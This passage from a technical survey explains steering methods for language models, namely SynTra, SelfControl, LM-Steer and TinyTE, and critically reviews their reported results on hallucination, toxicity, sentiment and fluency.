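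### Teaching honesty with a list of names

Some faults take too much work to detect at every training step. A model that summarises a meeting may hallucinate by adding details that are not in the transcript, and detecting this requires checking the summary closely against it. SynTra, the method in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, trains a prompt on an artificial task where hallucinations are easy to detect, in the hope that the prompt will also reduce them on real tasks.

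In the artificial task, the model receives 100 random names and must list the first five whose first name begins with a given letter. Any name in the answer that isn't on the list is a hallucination. Jones, Palangi and colleagues chose the task because models often fail at it. They had first tried asking models to reverse sentences or interleave two of them, but the resulting mistakes didn't resemble hallucination. They tested Orca and Vicuna, two 13-billion-parameter models derived from Llama. Each gave exactly the right answer less than 1 percent of the time, and fewer than 17 percent of their answers contained only names from the list.

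SynTra trains a postfix of ten vectors at the input embeddings, 51,200 numbers in all, which comes right after the system message. The written system message already told the model to be honest and to use only the context provided, so the postfix had to improve on a sensible instruction. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{names}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}$$

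The first part is the negative log-probability of the one correct list of names. The second measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones on ordinary reading questions, to stop the postfix from learning quirks of the artificial task. Training used $\alpha$ = 0.5 and 50,000 examples of each kind.

The researchers then tested the models on three realistic tasks: answering search queries from ten retrieved passages (1,000 queries), answering questions about meetings (852) and writing clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients (207). GPT-4 compared each output with its source, and any unsupported content counted as a hallucination. For comparison, they fine-tuned all the weights on the same data. The table gives the percentage of outputs with a hallucination.

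| Model and training | Search | Meetings | Clinical notes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, unmodified | 12.2 | 18.1 | 47.0 | 25.8 |
| All weights, names only | 23.7 | 24.8 | 45.4 | 31.3 |
| All weights, names and reading questions | 19.6 | 28.0 | 47.0 | 31.5 |
| Postfix, names only | 9.9 | 16.2 | 44.8 | 23.6 |
| Postfix, names and reading questions | 10.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 | 18.3 |
| Vicuna, unmodified | 26.2 | 31.4 | 50.2 | 35.9 |
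| All weights, names only | 51.3 | 56.9 | 66.3 | 58.2 |
| All weights, names and reading questions | 21.1 | 29.4 | 50.5 | 33.7 |
| Postfix, names only | 26.2 | 35.7 | 83.1 | 48.3 |
| Postfix, names and reading questions | 24.6 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 |

On Orca, the postfix reduced hallucination on all three tasks, while fine-tuning the whole model increased it on average. Most of the reduction came from the clinical notes. The other two tasks improved by only about two points each, with standard errors of about one point.

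The evidence from Vicuna is weaker. The paper claims a reduction on every task and model, but the rate for meetings rose from 31.4 to 33.3 percent. With reading questions included, fine-tuning all the weights was about as good as the postfix on average and better on two of the three tasks. The researchers chose the postfix's training settings on Orca and reused them on Vicuna, which may explain part of the difference.

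A model can also avoid hallucinations by writing less. To check for this, the researchers counted medical terms in the clinical notes. On Orca, the postfix removed 19 percent of the terms that didn't appear in the conversation but only 1 percent of those that did. On Vicuna, it removed 32 and 15 percent respectively, so part of Vicuna's improvement came from leaving out correct details. After fine-tuning on names alone, Vicuna's notes contained almost no correct terms (0.2 per note instead of 17.6).

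Training on the artificial task can have unwanted side effects, such as removing line breaks from clinical notes. The correct lists of names never contain line breaks, but clinical notes with several sections normally do. After training on names alone, the share of Vicuna's notes with line breaks fell from 83 percent to 28 percent with the postfix and to 23 percent with full fine-tuning. Adding the reading questions raised the share to 57 percent with the postfix and 83 percent with full fine-tuning.

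Full fine-tuning fitted the names task better than the postfix but transferred worse, so the researchers suspect that it learns more of these irrelevant features. Prefixes had a similar advantage on unfamiliar topics in Li and Liang's experiments. However, the researchers didn't test LoRA, and they copied the settings for full fine-tuning from Vicuna's original training. The comparison therefore shows only that a ten-vector postfix can transfer better than full fine-tuning with those settings.

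### Letting the model judge itself

SelfControl, which Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller*, introduced, needs neither labelled examples nor a separate classifier. It appends a written question to the model's answer, such as "Your response was happy. Yes or No?", and reads off the probabilities of the two replies. The score is

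$$S = \sigma(\log P_{\text{yes}} - \log P_{\text{no}}) = \frac{P_{\text{yes}}}{P_{\text{yes}} + P_{\text{no}}}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.1, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The software samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It then computes how small changes to the input's stored keys and values would affect that score, adjusts the keys and values slightly to raise it, and samples again. After a few rounds, the model answers from an altered representation of the input.

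This procedure took 55 seconds in the researchers' timing test, compared with 5.8 for the unmodified model. A second version therefore trains a prefix to reproduce the changes. The researchers ran the slow procedure on 100 inputs, collected up to 800 altered representations $H_i^*$ and kept those with high scores. They then trained vectors at the input embeddings and at every layer to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \lVert H_i^* - H_i(P) \rVert^2$$

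where $H_i(P)$ is the representation of input *i* with the prefix in place. Akar's suffix learned to imitate a steering vector in much the same way. With the prefix, the running time was again 5.8 seconds.

#### Toxicity

Cai and colleagues used openings from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective API. Model Arithmetic, the strongest rival, changes token probabilities during generation.

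| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.440 | 0.427 | 0.394 |
| Written system message | 0.415 | 0.452 | 0.497 |
| Model Arithmetic | 0.336 | 0.267 | 0.244 |
| SelfControl, run on each input | 0.285 | 0.282 | 0.312 |
| SelfControl, prefix | 0.314 | 0.259 | 0.259 |

The prefix reduced toxicity by between 29 and 39 percent, and on two of the three models it did better than the slow procedure used to train it. Model Arithmetic had slightly lower toxicity on Llama 3.1, but its perplexity was 19.1, compared with 2.5 for the prefix and 3.3 for the unmodified model. The written system message made two of the models more toxic, perhaps because chat models don't follow instructions well when the task is to continue a sentence.

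A control experiment casts doubt on the explanation for these results. The researchers replaced the computed gradient with a random vector but still searched for the step size that gave the best score. Toxicity fell further on Llama 2, to 0.264, but on Mistral it was 0.296, slightly worse than with the gradient. Much of the slow procedure's benefit may therefore come from trying several changes and keeping the one the model scores highest. Training vectors at every layer did help the prefix. With input embeddings alone, toxicity was higher, at 0.377 on Llama 2 and 0.278 on Mistral.

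#### Privacy and other traits

In the privacy test, the model saw five examples of people's email addresses being revealed and then had to complete another person's address. The unmodified model scored 58 for giving the complete correct address and 99 for giving the correct domain (lower is better). A written instruction to protect privacy barely lowered the scores, to 57 and 98. Both versions of SelfControl reduced them to zero. The test didn't measure whether the model would still give an address when it should, such as when a user asks it to copy one from a letter.

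The prefix was less successful at mathematics. On GSM8K, Mistral answered 26.6 percent of questions correctly without help, 27.1 percent with the prefix and 37.3 percent with the slow procedure. A written instruction to reason step by step reached 35.0 percent. The researchers think 100 training inputs were too few. Or better reasoning may require a different change for each problem, which a fixed prefix can't supply.

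GPT-3.5 rated the answers on five emotion scales, where lower was better. The prefix beat a written instruction on anger, fear, surprise and disgust, though only very narrowly on two of them. The instruction was far better on happiness, scoring 1.73 against the prefix's 4.11.

The truthfulness test measured only whether Llama 2 13B could tell if statements such as "Paris is in France" were true. A single step of the slow procedure raised accuracy from 91.7 to 97.7 percent, but on negated statements ("Paris is not in France") it stayed at 56 percent, close to guessing. The researchers didn't test the prefix on this task.

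A model's ability to judge its own answers also limits what the method can achieve. A model can probably detect an insult or an email address in its own text, even if it is prone to writing them. But if it has learned to treat a false statement as true, it will tend to approve answers that repeat the statement, and the gradient updates will then make such answers more likely.

### From older to current models

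The experiments with learned prompts described here used models from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3.1 (2024). Lorandi and Belz published their comparison in 2026, but they tested systems from 2023 and earlier and didn't measure toxicity. It is therefore unclear how much a soft prompt would add to the refusals or honesty of a current model, which has usually had extensive safety training already. If a model rarely produces toxic text, a prefix has little toxicity to remove, and written prompts become a better alternative as models get better at following instructions.

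The importance of the loss is less likely to depend on the age of the model, since Wu and colleagues' preference loss improved trained steering on Gemma models in 2025. A fair test of a safety prompt on a current model would use the same frozen weights and the same number of vectors for each loss, include a carefully written instruction as a baseline, and count refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

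## LM-Steer: a linear change to the output word embeddings

LM-Steer acts at the last step, where the model scores the candidate next tokens, and leaves the context unchanged, whereas soft prompts change what the model attends to. Han and colleagues presented the method at the language-processing conference ACL 2024, where it won an Outstanding Paper Award according to their slides, *LM-Steer* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The similarly named LLMSteer is an unrelated method that increases the attention weights of selected tokens in a reused document (Gu, Yao and colleagues, *LLMSTEER*).

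### The method

LM-Steer replaces each output word embedding $e_v$ with

$$e'_v = (I + \epsilon W)\, e_v$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The trained matrix *W* is *d* × *d*, where *d* is the embedding dimension. In GPT-2 large, *d* is 1,280, so *W* has about 1.6 million numbers. All tokens share *W*, so similar embeddings change in similar ways, including those of words that never occur in the training examples.

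To train *W*, the developer collects texts in the wanted style and, if possible, texts in the opposite style. The steering value stays at a small constant, $\epsilon_0 = 0.001$, and gradient descent adjusts *W* to maximise

$$\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{wanted}} \log P_{\epsilon_0 W}(x) \;+ \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{unwanted}} \log P_{-\epsilon_0 W}(x)$$

The size of $\epsilon_0$ is arbitrary, because halving it and doubling every number in *W* gives the same model.

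The gradient shows what *W* learns. For one token *v* of a wanted text, with hidden state *c*, the gradient of the log-probability is

$$\frac{\partial \log P(v \mid c)}{\partial W} = \epsilon_0\, c\,(e_v - \bar e)^\top$$

where $\bar e$ is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the steered model currently gives them. Each training step therefore strengthens the link between this kind of context and the difference between the actual next word and the words the model expected. For unwanted texts the sign is reversed, so *W* learns to avoid the words that those texts use in such contexts.

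Wanted and unwanted texts also share features. Toxic and polite online comments, for example, both differ from the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. These shared features cancel out in *W* only if both sets contribute equally. Han and colleagues therefore train a second, "dummy" matrix alongside *W*, using $W + W_{\text{dummy}}$ for wanted texts and $-W + W_{\text{dummy}}$ for unwanted ones. The dummy matrix has the same sign in both cases, so it can absorb what the two sets share and leave the difference to *W*. This addresses the same problem that Zhang and Song's simplest soft prompt had, which was meant only to make the model's text positive but also made the model write about films.

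Training took 1,000 steps on a single 16 GB Tesla V100, a graphics processor from 2017. Afterwards, the user picks a steering value and generates text as usual. A value of $5\epsilon_0$ makes the change to the embeddings five times as large as in training, and a negative value steers the text toward the unwanted style.

#### The same change, made to the hidden state

The software doesn't have to transform some 50,000 embeddings. Moving the matrix to the other side of the dot product gives the same logits:

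$$c^\top (I + \epsilon W)\, e_v = \big(c + \epsilon W^\top c\big)^\top e_v$$

LM-Steer can be applied by adding $\epsilon W^\top c$ to the last hidden state $c$ once per generated token, instead of changing the output embeddings themselves. Han and colleagues implement it this way, apart from a transpose that makes no difference when *W* is learned. This is faster, and it leaves the input embeddings unchanged in models that use the same table for input and output embeddings. LM-Steer is therefore also a kind of activation steering, but the added vector depends on the hidden state instead of being fixed.

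### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has three words with two-dimensional embeddings: "lovely" (1, 0), "awful" (0, 1) and "fine" (0.5, 0.5). Let $\epsilon W$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 0.5 and −0.5. Steering then multiplies the first number of each embedding by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, which gives (1.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25).

The table shows the result for two contexts, one with hidden state *c* = (1, 1) and one with *c* = (1, 0).

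| Word | Logit, *c* = (1, 1) | Probability | Logit, *c* = (1, 0) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 1 → 1.5 | 0.33 → 0.51 | 1 → 1.5 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| awful | 1 → 0.5 | 0.33 → 0.19 | 0 → 0 | 0.19 → 0.13 |
| fine | 1 → 1 | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.31 → 0.28 |

In the first context, steering shifts the three logits by +0.5, −0.5 and 0. In the second, the same matrix shifts them by +0.5, 0 and +0.25. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and "lovely" gains 1 relative to "awful" in the first context but only 0.5 in the second. With *c* = (−1, 0), the shifts would be −0.5, 0 and −0.25, which would make "lovely" less likely.

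A soft blacklist can't do this because the learned offset it adds to each token's logit is the same in every context. If fitted to the first context, it would add +0.5, −0.5 and 0 in the second context too, giving probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, a larger shift than LM-Steer's. A blacklist that discourages "shoot" does so in both threats and photography advice, whereas LM-Steer could in principle distinguish them if the hidden states differ in a suitable way.

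Han and colleagues point out that adding a fixed vector *w* to the hidden state amounts to a soft blacklist, because it shifts the logit of each token *v* by $\epsilon\, w \cdot e_v$ in every context. But a fixed vector can't generally produce every soft blacklist. In GPT-2 large, *w* has 1,280 numbers, which is too few to set the offsets of all 50,257 tokens independently.

### What the theorems prove

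The paper gives two theoretical arguments for changing embeddings with a matrix. Both are about idealised models, and neither implies that a good *W* exists for GPT-2 or Llama.

#### Style as a starting state

The first argument uses a hidden Markov model, a simple sequence generator that is always in one of *n* hidden states. At each step it emits a word, with probabilities that depend on the current state, and then moves at random to the next state. Han and colleagues describe each state by a vector with a semantic part, for what the text is about, and a condition part, for a property such as its tone.

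They compare two such mechanisms that start with the same semantic part but different condition parts, such as rude and polite. If a language model reproduces the first mechanism exactly, the theorem guarantees a matrix that transforms its word embeddings so that the model reproduces the second. The proof first builds a matrix that rescales the condition part of the starting state from rude to polite. It then shows that, under certain assumptions, rescaling at the start and then generating gives the same probabilities as generating and then rescaling at the output.

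The proof relies on strong assumptions. Across all states, the dimensions of the state vectors must have equal size and be uncorrelated, and certain products of three dimensions must sum to zero. The proof also requires at least as many embedding dimensions as hidden states. GPT-2 large has 1,280 embedding dimensions, so for that model the proof covers mechanisms with at most 1,280 states, which is very few for English.

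To check that the assumptions can all hold at once, Han and colleagues ran a numerical search for a mechanism with 200 states and 21 dimensions. From four random starting points, a penalty for violating the assumptions fell from above 1 to below 0.00001, so mechanisms that satisfy them very probably exist. However, the search used no text, so it provides no evidence that any such mechanism resembles a language.

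Another assumption replaces softmax. In the theorem, the dot product $c \cdot e_v$ is itself the probability of the next word, whereas in a real model it is a logit. The same matrix then has a different effect:

$$\text{theorem: } P'(v \mid c) = P(v \mid c) + \epsilon\, c^\top W e_v \qquad\quad \text{real model: } P'(v \mid c) \propto P(v \mid c)\, e^{\,\epsilon\, c^\top W e_v}$$

Steering adds to probabilities in the first case and multiplies them in the second. If a word has a probability of 1 percent and the shift is −0.02, the first formula gives −1 percent, which is impossible, and the second gives about 0.98 percent. The theorem is a reason to try a linear transformation, but the evidence for LM-Steer comes from the experiments.

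#### Universality

The second argument is that LM-Steer can represent any shift between two styles. For any two distributions $D_1$ and $D_2$ over texts of limited length, there are hidden states, embeddings and a matrix *W* such that subtracting *W* produces $D_1$ and adding it produces $D_2$.

The proof builds a lookup table. Every possible beginning of a text, including the candidate next word, gets a separate dimension. There, the word's embedding stores the average of the word's probabilities under $D_1$ and $D_2$, and *W* stores their difference divided by their sum. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.2 under $D_1$ and 0.6 under $D_2$. The embedding then contains 0.4 and *W* contains 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Adding *W* gives the probability under $D_2$, 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, and subtracting it gives the probability under $D_1$, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Here too, the dot product is the probability and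 there is no softmax.

With GPT-2's vocabulary and texts of 20 tokens, this table would need about $10^{94}$ dimensions. More importantly, the proof relies on hidden states and embeddings chosen to suit the two distributions, whereas in a frozen model these are fixed and only *W* can change. If the model has the same hidden state after two texts, any *W* shifts the logits after both by the same amounts. The theorem therefore doesn't show that *W* is sufficient for a given model, just as the constructions of special transformers for soft prompts don't show what a prompt can do with Llama.

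### Detoxification on GPT-2

In their toxicity experiment, Han and colleagues trained *W* on labelled online comments from the Jigsaw collection. They steered with $5\epsilon_0$ and ran the standard test on 10,000 non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The table compares methods on GPT-2 large. Embedding tuning trains all the word embeddings with the same procedure, and MuCoLa searches for a continuation that satisfies a classifier.

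| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.365 | 0.210 | 21.11 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |
| MuCoLa | 0.308 | 0.088 | 29.92 |
| Embedding tuning | 0.289 | 0.095 | 20.41 |
| Soft blacklist | 0.270 | 0.154 | 18.28 |
| LM-Steer | 0.249 | 0.089 | 28.26 |

The unmodified small GPT-2 scored 0.527 and 0.520 with a perplexity of 25.45. The results don't include the unmodified large model, so they don't show how much each method reduced fluency.

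LM-Steer has the lowest average maximum toxicity, and its toxicity probability is practically the same as MuCoLa's. Its lead over the two simplest baselines, the soft blacklist and embedding tuning, is less clear. The soft blacklist's average maximum toxicity is only 0.021 higher, which suggests that much of detoxification consists of avoiding certain words in every context. Context seems to matter more for toxicity probability, where LM-Steer's figure is 42 percent lower than the soft blacklist's. But both baselines produced much more fluent text, and either might have matched LM-Steer if it had been steered more strongly, until its perplexity also reached 28.

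Han and colleagues suspect that embedding tuning did worse because it made the model forget some of what it learned in pretraining. The tuned model's low perplexity doesn't support this explanation, although perplexity would not detect lost knowledge. Embedding tuning also trains the vectors of the whole vocabulary, about 64 million numbers in GPT-2 large, compared with 1.6 million for *W*.

The LoRA result may be due more to the training loss than to where the trained parameters are added. LM-Steer learns from both toxic and polite comments. If the LoRA learned only from the polite ones, it had the same disadvantage as the soft prompts trained only on the likelihood of good examples. Changing LoRA's rank from 8 to 64 made little difference, with average maximum toxicity between 0.351 and 0.365. Combining LoRA with LM-Steer gave an average maximum toxicity of 0.258 and a perplexity of 41.78,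 both worse than LM-Steer alone.

#### What human raters thought

Four students compared 50 texts from LM-Steer with texts from each of three other models. Most toxicity comparisons were ties, as expected with non-toxic openings. Against plain GPT-2, LM-Steer's text was less toxic in 24.5 percent of comparisons and more toxic in 19 percent. Han and colleagues call such differences significant, but if each student judged all 50 pairs, these percentages represent 49 and 38 judgements, and chance could easily produce that gap. LM-Steer's lead over DExperts is smaller (24 percent to 19.5), and its lead over LoRA is somewhat more convincing (19 percent to 11.5).

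The raters also found LM-Steer's text more relevant to the opening than DExperts' text, by 32 percent to 11.5 percent. LM-Steer and plain GPT-2 were nearly equal in fluency, at 21 and 21.5 percent, so the rise in perplexity may be hard for people to notice.

#### Stronger steering

Because $\epsilon$ is a single number, the user can adjust the strength without retraining. Han and colleagues chose $5\epsilon_0$ after testing eight values on a separate set of openings.

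| Steering value | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon_0$ | 0.542 | 0.560 | 24.20 | 0.85 |
| $3\epsilon_0$ | 0.419 | 0.278 | 24.83 | 0.84 |
| $5\epsilon_0$ | 0.370 | 0.198 | 26.37 | 0.83 |
| $8\epsilon_0$ | 0.306 | 0.118 | 31.32 | 0.80 |

As the steering strength increases, toxicity falls steadily, while perplexity hardly changes at first and then rises faster. The strength used in training, $\epsilon_0$, seems to have had little or no effect, since toxicity was as high as in the unmodified small GPT-2. At $5\epsilon_0$, average maximum toxicity was 0.370, far above the 0.249 in the main test. The two tests used different openings, but the gap between these scores is larger than the one between LM-Steer and LoRA in the main test, so the exact scores depend heavily on the set-up.

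One published series of samples, each continuing the word "What", shows effects that the numbers don't measure. Strong negative steering produces an insult, and no steering produces a sentence about car engines. At $3\epsilon_0$ the output is a question about what is on the reader's mind, written twice in a row, and at $5\epsilon_0$ it is a muddled remark about Netflix. These last two outputs aren't toxic, but they are no better written than the sentence about engines.

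#### Thirty examples

LM-Steer can reduce toxicity with very little training data. With 30 examples, it reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.322, lower than LoRA's score with the normal training set. However, Han and colleagues found a good balance between toxicity and fluency only with more than 3,000 examples. This makes sense because the matrix has 1.6 million numbers. A few dozen comments are enough to identify a direction that separates insults from other words, but they leave most of the matrix poorly determined, and the resulting shifts can disturb unrelated word choices.

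### Sentiment control

For sentiment, the training data were film reviews. The model continued neutral or negative sentences from web pages, and a classifier judged whether the continuations were positive.

| Method, steering toward positive | Positive after neutral opening | Positive after negative opening | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unmodified | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| LoRA | 26.9% | 7.2% | 158.6 |
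| Soft blacklist | 86.4% | 25.6% | 99.5 |
| DExperts, large | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |
| LM-Steer, GPT-2 large | 90.7% | 41.2% | 41.2 |
| LM-Steer, GPT-2 medium | 95.4% | 57.0% | 67.7 |

Here LM-Steer clearly beats the soft blacklist on both control and fluency. A likely reason is that sentiment depends more on how words combine. For example, "not bad at all" is praise, but a fixed penalty on "bad" makes the phrase less likely.

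The LoRA row is too unreliable to use. A LoRA trained to make text positive made it less positive than the unmodified model did after neutral openings, and its perplexity of 159 suggests the text was badly damaged. Its training probably went wrong, which also makes the LoRA toxicity result less trustworthy.

Steering toward negative sentiment worked less well, even though the method uses the same matrix for both directions and only changes its sign. After positive openings, 55 percent of the continuations from the large steered model were still positive, compared with 36 percent for DExperts.

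### Adding two steers

Two trained matrices can act at once. The user adds them, each with its own steering value, and the logit shifts add up exactly:

$$c^\top (\epsilon_1 W_1 + \epsilon_2 W_2)\, e_v = \epsilon_1\, c^\top W_1 e_v + \epsilon_2\, c^\top W_2 e_v$$

Han and colleagues call this a linearity guarantee. It applies to the logits for a given hidden state, not to probabilities or to the qualities of the finished text. In the worked example, doubling the steering value would double the logit advantage of "lovely" over "awful" in the first context from 1 to 2, but would raise the ratio of their probabilities from 2.7 to 7.4. Once the steered model picks a different word, all later hidden states change.

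Han and colleagues combined a steer for sentiment with one for toxicity and varied the strength of both. Each had its intended effect, but they also influenced each other. Pushing toward negative sentiment tended to make the text more toxic, which is plausible because the two traits share much of their vocabulary. A developer who wants harsh but civil reviews would have to test the two steers together, because the results for each alone don't predict their combined effect.

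### Moving a steer to another model

A matrix trained on one model doesn't fit another, whose embeddings have different dimensions and meanings. LM-Steer can translate it without new training on labelled texts. Let *e* be the embedding of a word in the source model and *e′* its embedding in the target model. Han and colleagues took the 4,000 most common tokens that both vocabularies contain and fitted a matrix *H* so that $e \approx He'$. They then map the target's hidden state *c′* in the same way and obtain

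$$(Hc')^\top W (He') = c'^\top (H^\top W H)\, e'$$

The target model therefore uses $H^\top W H$ as its steering matrix.

A steer trained on GPT-2 large reduced toxicity in every model it was transferred to, from the small GPT-2 up to GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. With the transferred steer, the small and medium GPT-2 had toxicity scores of 0.307 and 0.308, close to DExperts. Steers trained directly on these two models scored 0.296 and 0.215, so the transferred steer was almost as good on the small model and clearly worse on the medium one.

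Transferred steers were also unstable. Large steering values disrupted the text, so Han and colleagues had to reduce the value to $0.5\epsilon_0$, a tenth of the usual one. They attribute this to the fact that a linear map only roughly relates the embeddings of two models.

The formula may contribute to the problem. If $e = He'$, the original logit $c \cdot e$ equals $(H^\top c) \cdot e'$, so the target model produces the same logits when its hidden state is $c' = H^\top c$. The method assumes $c = Hc'$. These two agree when *H* is a rotation, but the fitting procedure doesn't require it to be one. Suppose the only difference between the models is that the target's embeddings are half as long and its hidden states twice as long. Then *H* doubles every vector, and $H^\top W H$ is four times *W*, although *W* itself would have been correct. Such an error would make the steer too strong, and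 a smaller steering value would partly correct it.

### Reading the matrix

Singular value decomposition, a standard way to take a matrix apart, makes it possible to see what *W* has learned. It writes *W* as a sum of simple pieces, ordered by size, and the logit shift then becomes

$$\epsilon\, c^\top W e_v = \epsilon \sum_k \sigma_k\, (c \cdot u_k)(r_k \cdot e_v)$$

Each piece *k* has a strength $\sigma_k$, a direction $u_k$ that measures a feature of the context, and a direction $r_k$ that measures a feature of the word. One interprets a piece by finding the words whose embeddings have the largest dot products with $r_k$.

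For the toxicity steer, the two strongest pieces mostly match insults such as "idiot", "stupid" and "loser". Later pieces are less clear. One matches "lies" and "manipulation" along with swear words, and another matches "disabled", "gun", "destructive", "Republicans" and "Jeb". The steer may therefore discourage talk about politics or disability as well as abuse, which is the risk Gehman and colleagues describe for toxicity classifiers.

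The word lists may make the matrix look somewhat more toxic than it is. Each direction has two ends, with 20 words at each, and the decomposition doesn't show which end the steer suppresses. Han and colleagues scored both groups with the Perspective API toxicity classifier and kept the more toxic one. They also discarded three pieces that matched mostly symbols and non-English words. A better test would remove one piece from *W* and measure how the output changes.

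LM-Steer can also mark the words that make a text toxic. It compares each token's log-probability with and without steering and finds the short stretch of text where the difference is largest. In toxic sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, it picked out insults, curses and sexually explicit words, but also words that are merely controversial.

### Larger and newer models

Under LM-Steer, toxicity increases with model size in the Pythia family, a set of open models trained on the same data. The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, had an average maximum toxicity of 0.208, though its perplexity was 86. With 410 million parameters, toxicity was 0.255 and perplexity was 37. With 2.8 billion, toxicity was 0.328 and perplexity was 33. Han and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to control.

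Size may not be the only cause. The same steering value can have a different effect in each model because the shift depends on the lengths of the model's hidden states and embeddings, so a larger model might need a higher value. The unsteered Pythia models may also differ in toxicity, but there are no figures for them. On GPT-J, which is twice as large as the largest Pythia model in the test, steering lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.364 to 0.265 while perplexity stayed at about 18.

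#### Independent tests

Two studies from 2025 tested LM-Steer on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and both found that its effect varied widely. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) used openings about minority groups. They trained *W* only on hate speech and subtracted it, so their version lacks the contrast with polite text. For each model, they chose the steering value that lowered toxicity most without exceeding a limit on perplexity. The table gives the toxicity probability for openings about people with disabilities, a group the training data didn't cover. It also gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad test with four answer options per question.

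| Model | Toxicity, unmodified | Toxicity, LM-Steer | Toxicity, DExperts | MMLU, unmodified | MMLU, LM-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 32.1% | 29.7% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 34.4% | 30.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 41.7% | 40.8% |

LM-Steer reduced toxicity in every model, though barely in OPT. It also lowered MMLU accuracy, a drop that Han and colleagues could not have detected with their fluency measures. Falcon lost about a third of its margin over the 25 percent expected from guessing. Falcon's perplexity also nearly tripled, from 10.7 to 29.1, while Llama 2's rose only from 8.6 to 10.2.

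The same steering value also had different effects on different models. One setting raised OPT's perplexity from 17 to 52 but Llama 2's only to about 10, so a developer has to tune the value again for each model. Lu and colleagues' own method, which fine-tunes the model on synthetic text, reduced toxicity more on three of the four models and slightly less than DExperts on Falcon, though its output was less varied at its most effective setting. They designed the comparison around their own method, a rival to LM-Steer, but they tuned LM-Steer separately for each model.

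The other study, *EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes a software toolkit for steering and uses more recent models. Its safety score is the share of outputs with toxicity below 0.5 on 1,200 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and its sentiment score is the share of positive outputs.

| Method | Safety, Gemma-2-9B | Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | Sentiment, Gemma-2-9B | Sentiment, Qwen2.5-7B |
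|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.3 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 55.5 |
| Automatically written prompt | 59.0 | 60.1 | 67.0 | 62.2 |
| Activation steering | 64.7 | 66.9 | 72.8 | 66.3 |
| LM-Steer | 63.8 | 73.5 | 60.4 | 59.4 |

LM-Steer had the best safety result of any method on Qwen and was about level with activation steering on Gemma. On sentiment, it barely improved on the unmodified models and fell far short of the 90 percent that Han and colleagues report for GPT-2. It also reduced fluency. On Qwen's sentiment test, a score based on word sequences fell from 5.03 to 3.32, while activation steering left it unchanged. Xu and colleagues describe LM-Steer as sensitive to its training settings, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

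Work from 2026 still uses older models. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) includes LM-Steer as a baseline but runs its experiments on the same four models as Lu and colleagues. LM-Steer's side effects on other behaviour are also largely untested. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tested five other steering methods and found that reducing hallucination could shift a model's political views in either direction.

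### A method for wording

Han and colleagues state that LM-Steer is suited to controlling wording, but not to more complex goals such as controlling sentence structure or persuading by logical argument. This is because LM-Steer acts after the last layer, where it can't improve how the model processes a document or add a step to a calculation, except indirectly, when a different word changes the rest of the answer.

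A small experiment with GPT-J tested steering alongside written instructions. ChatGPT wrote ten prompts asking for reviews that mention flaws but stay appreciative overall. Without steering, 94 percent of the continuations were positive. A positive steer raised this to 97.2 percent, and a negative one lowered it only to 82.8 percent. By contrast, when GPT-2 large continued neutral openings, negative steering left just 8 percent of the continuations positive. The models and prompts differ, but the comparison suggests that a clear instruction in the context can outweigh much of a steer's effect.

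## Other small changes to input embeddings and the last hidden state

*Language Models Can be Efficiently Steered via Minimal Embedding Layer Transformations* (Tavares, Semedo and colleagues, 2025) introduced TinyTE, which adds one trained vector to every input embedding. This changes how the model represents the words it reads, whereas LM-Steer changes how it scores possible next words. TinyTE trains about 0.0001 percent as many parameters as full fine-tuning. Other recent methods add a vector to the last hidden state, just before the model computes its logits, and optimise that vector anew for each request.

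### One shift for every input token

Tavares and colleagues start from a general transformation of an input embedding *e*, $T(e) = We + b$, and fix *W* as the identity matrix. This leaves

$$T(e) = e + b$$

The trained vector *b* has 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2 2B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. All ordinary tokens receive the same shift, so the differences between their embeddings do not change. Setting *b* to zero restores the original model, whereas a soft prompt always adds positions to the context.

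A "gated" version uses two more trained numbers to set how many dimensions to shift based on the input's length. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes TinyLoRA, a form of LoRA that can be even smaller than TinyTE, with as few as one trained number.

The table compares methods on summarising news articles (scored with ROUGE-L) and translating between Czech and English (scored with BLEU).

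| Method | Summaries, Gemma-2 2B | Summaries, Llama 3.1 8B | Translation, Gemma-2 2B | Translation, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 21.6 | 22.5 | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| Prompt tuning, 1 vector | 30.1 | 33.8 | 25.1 | 29.2 |
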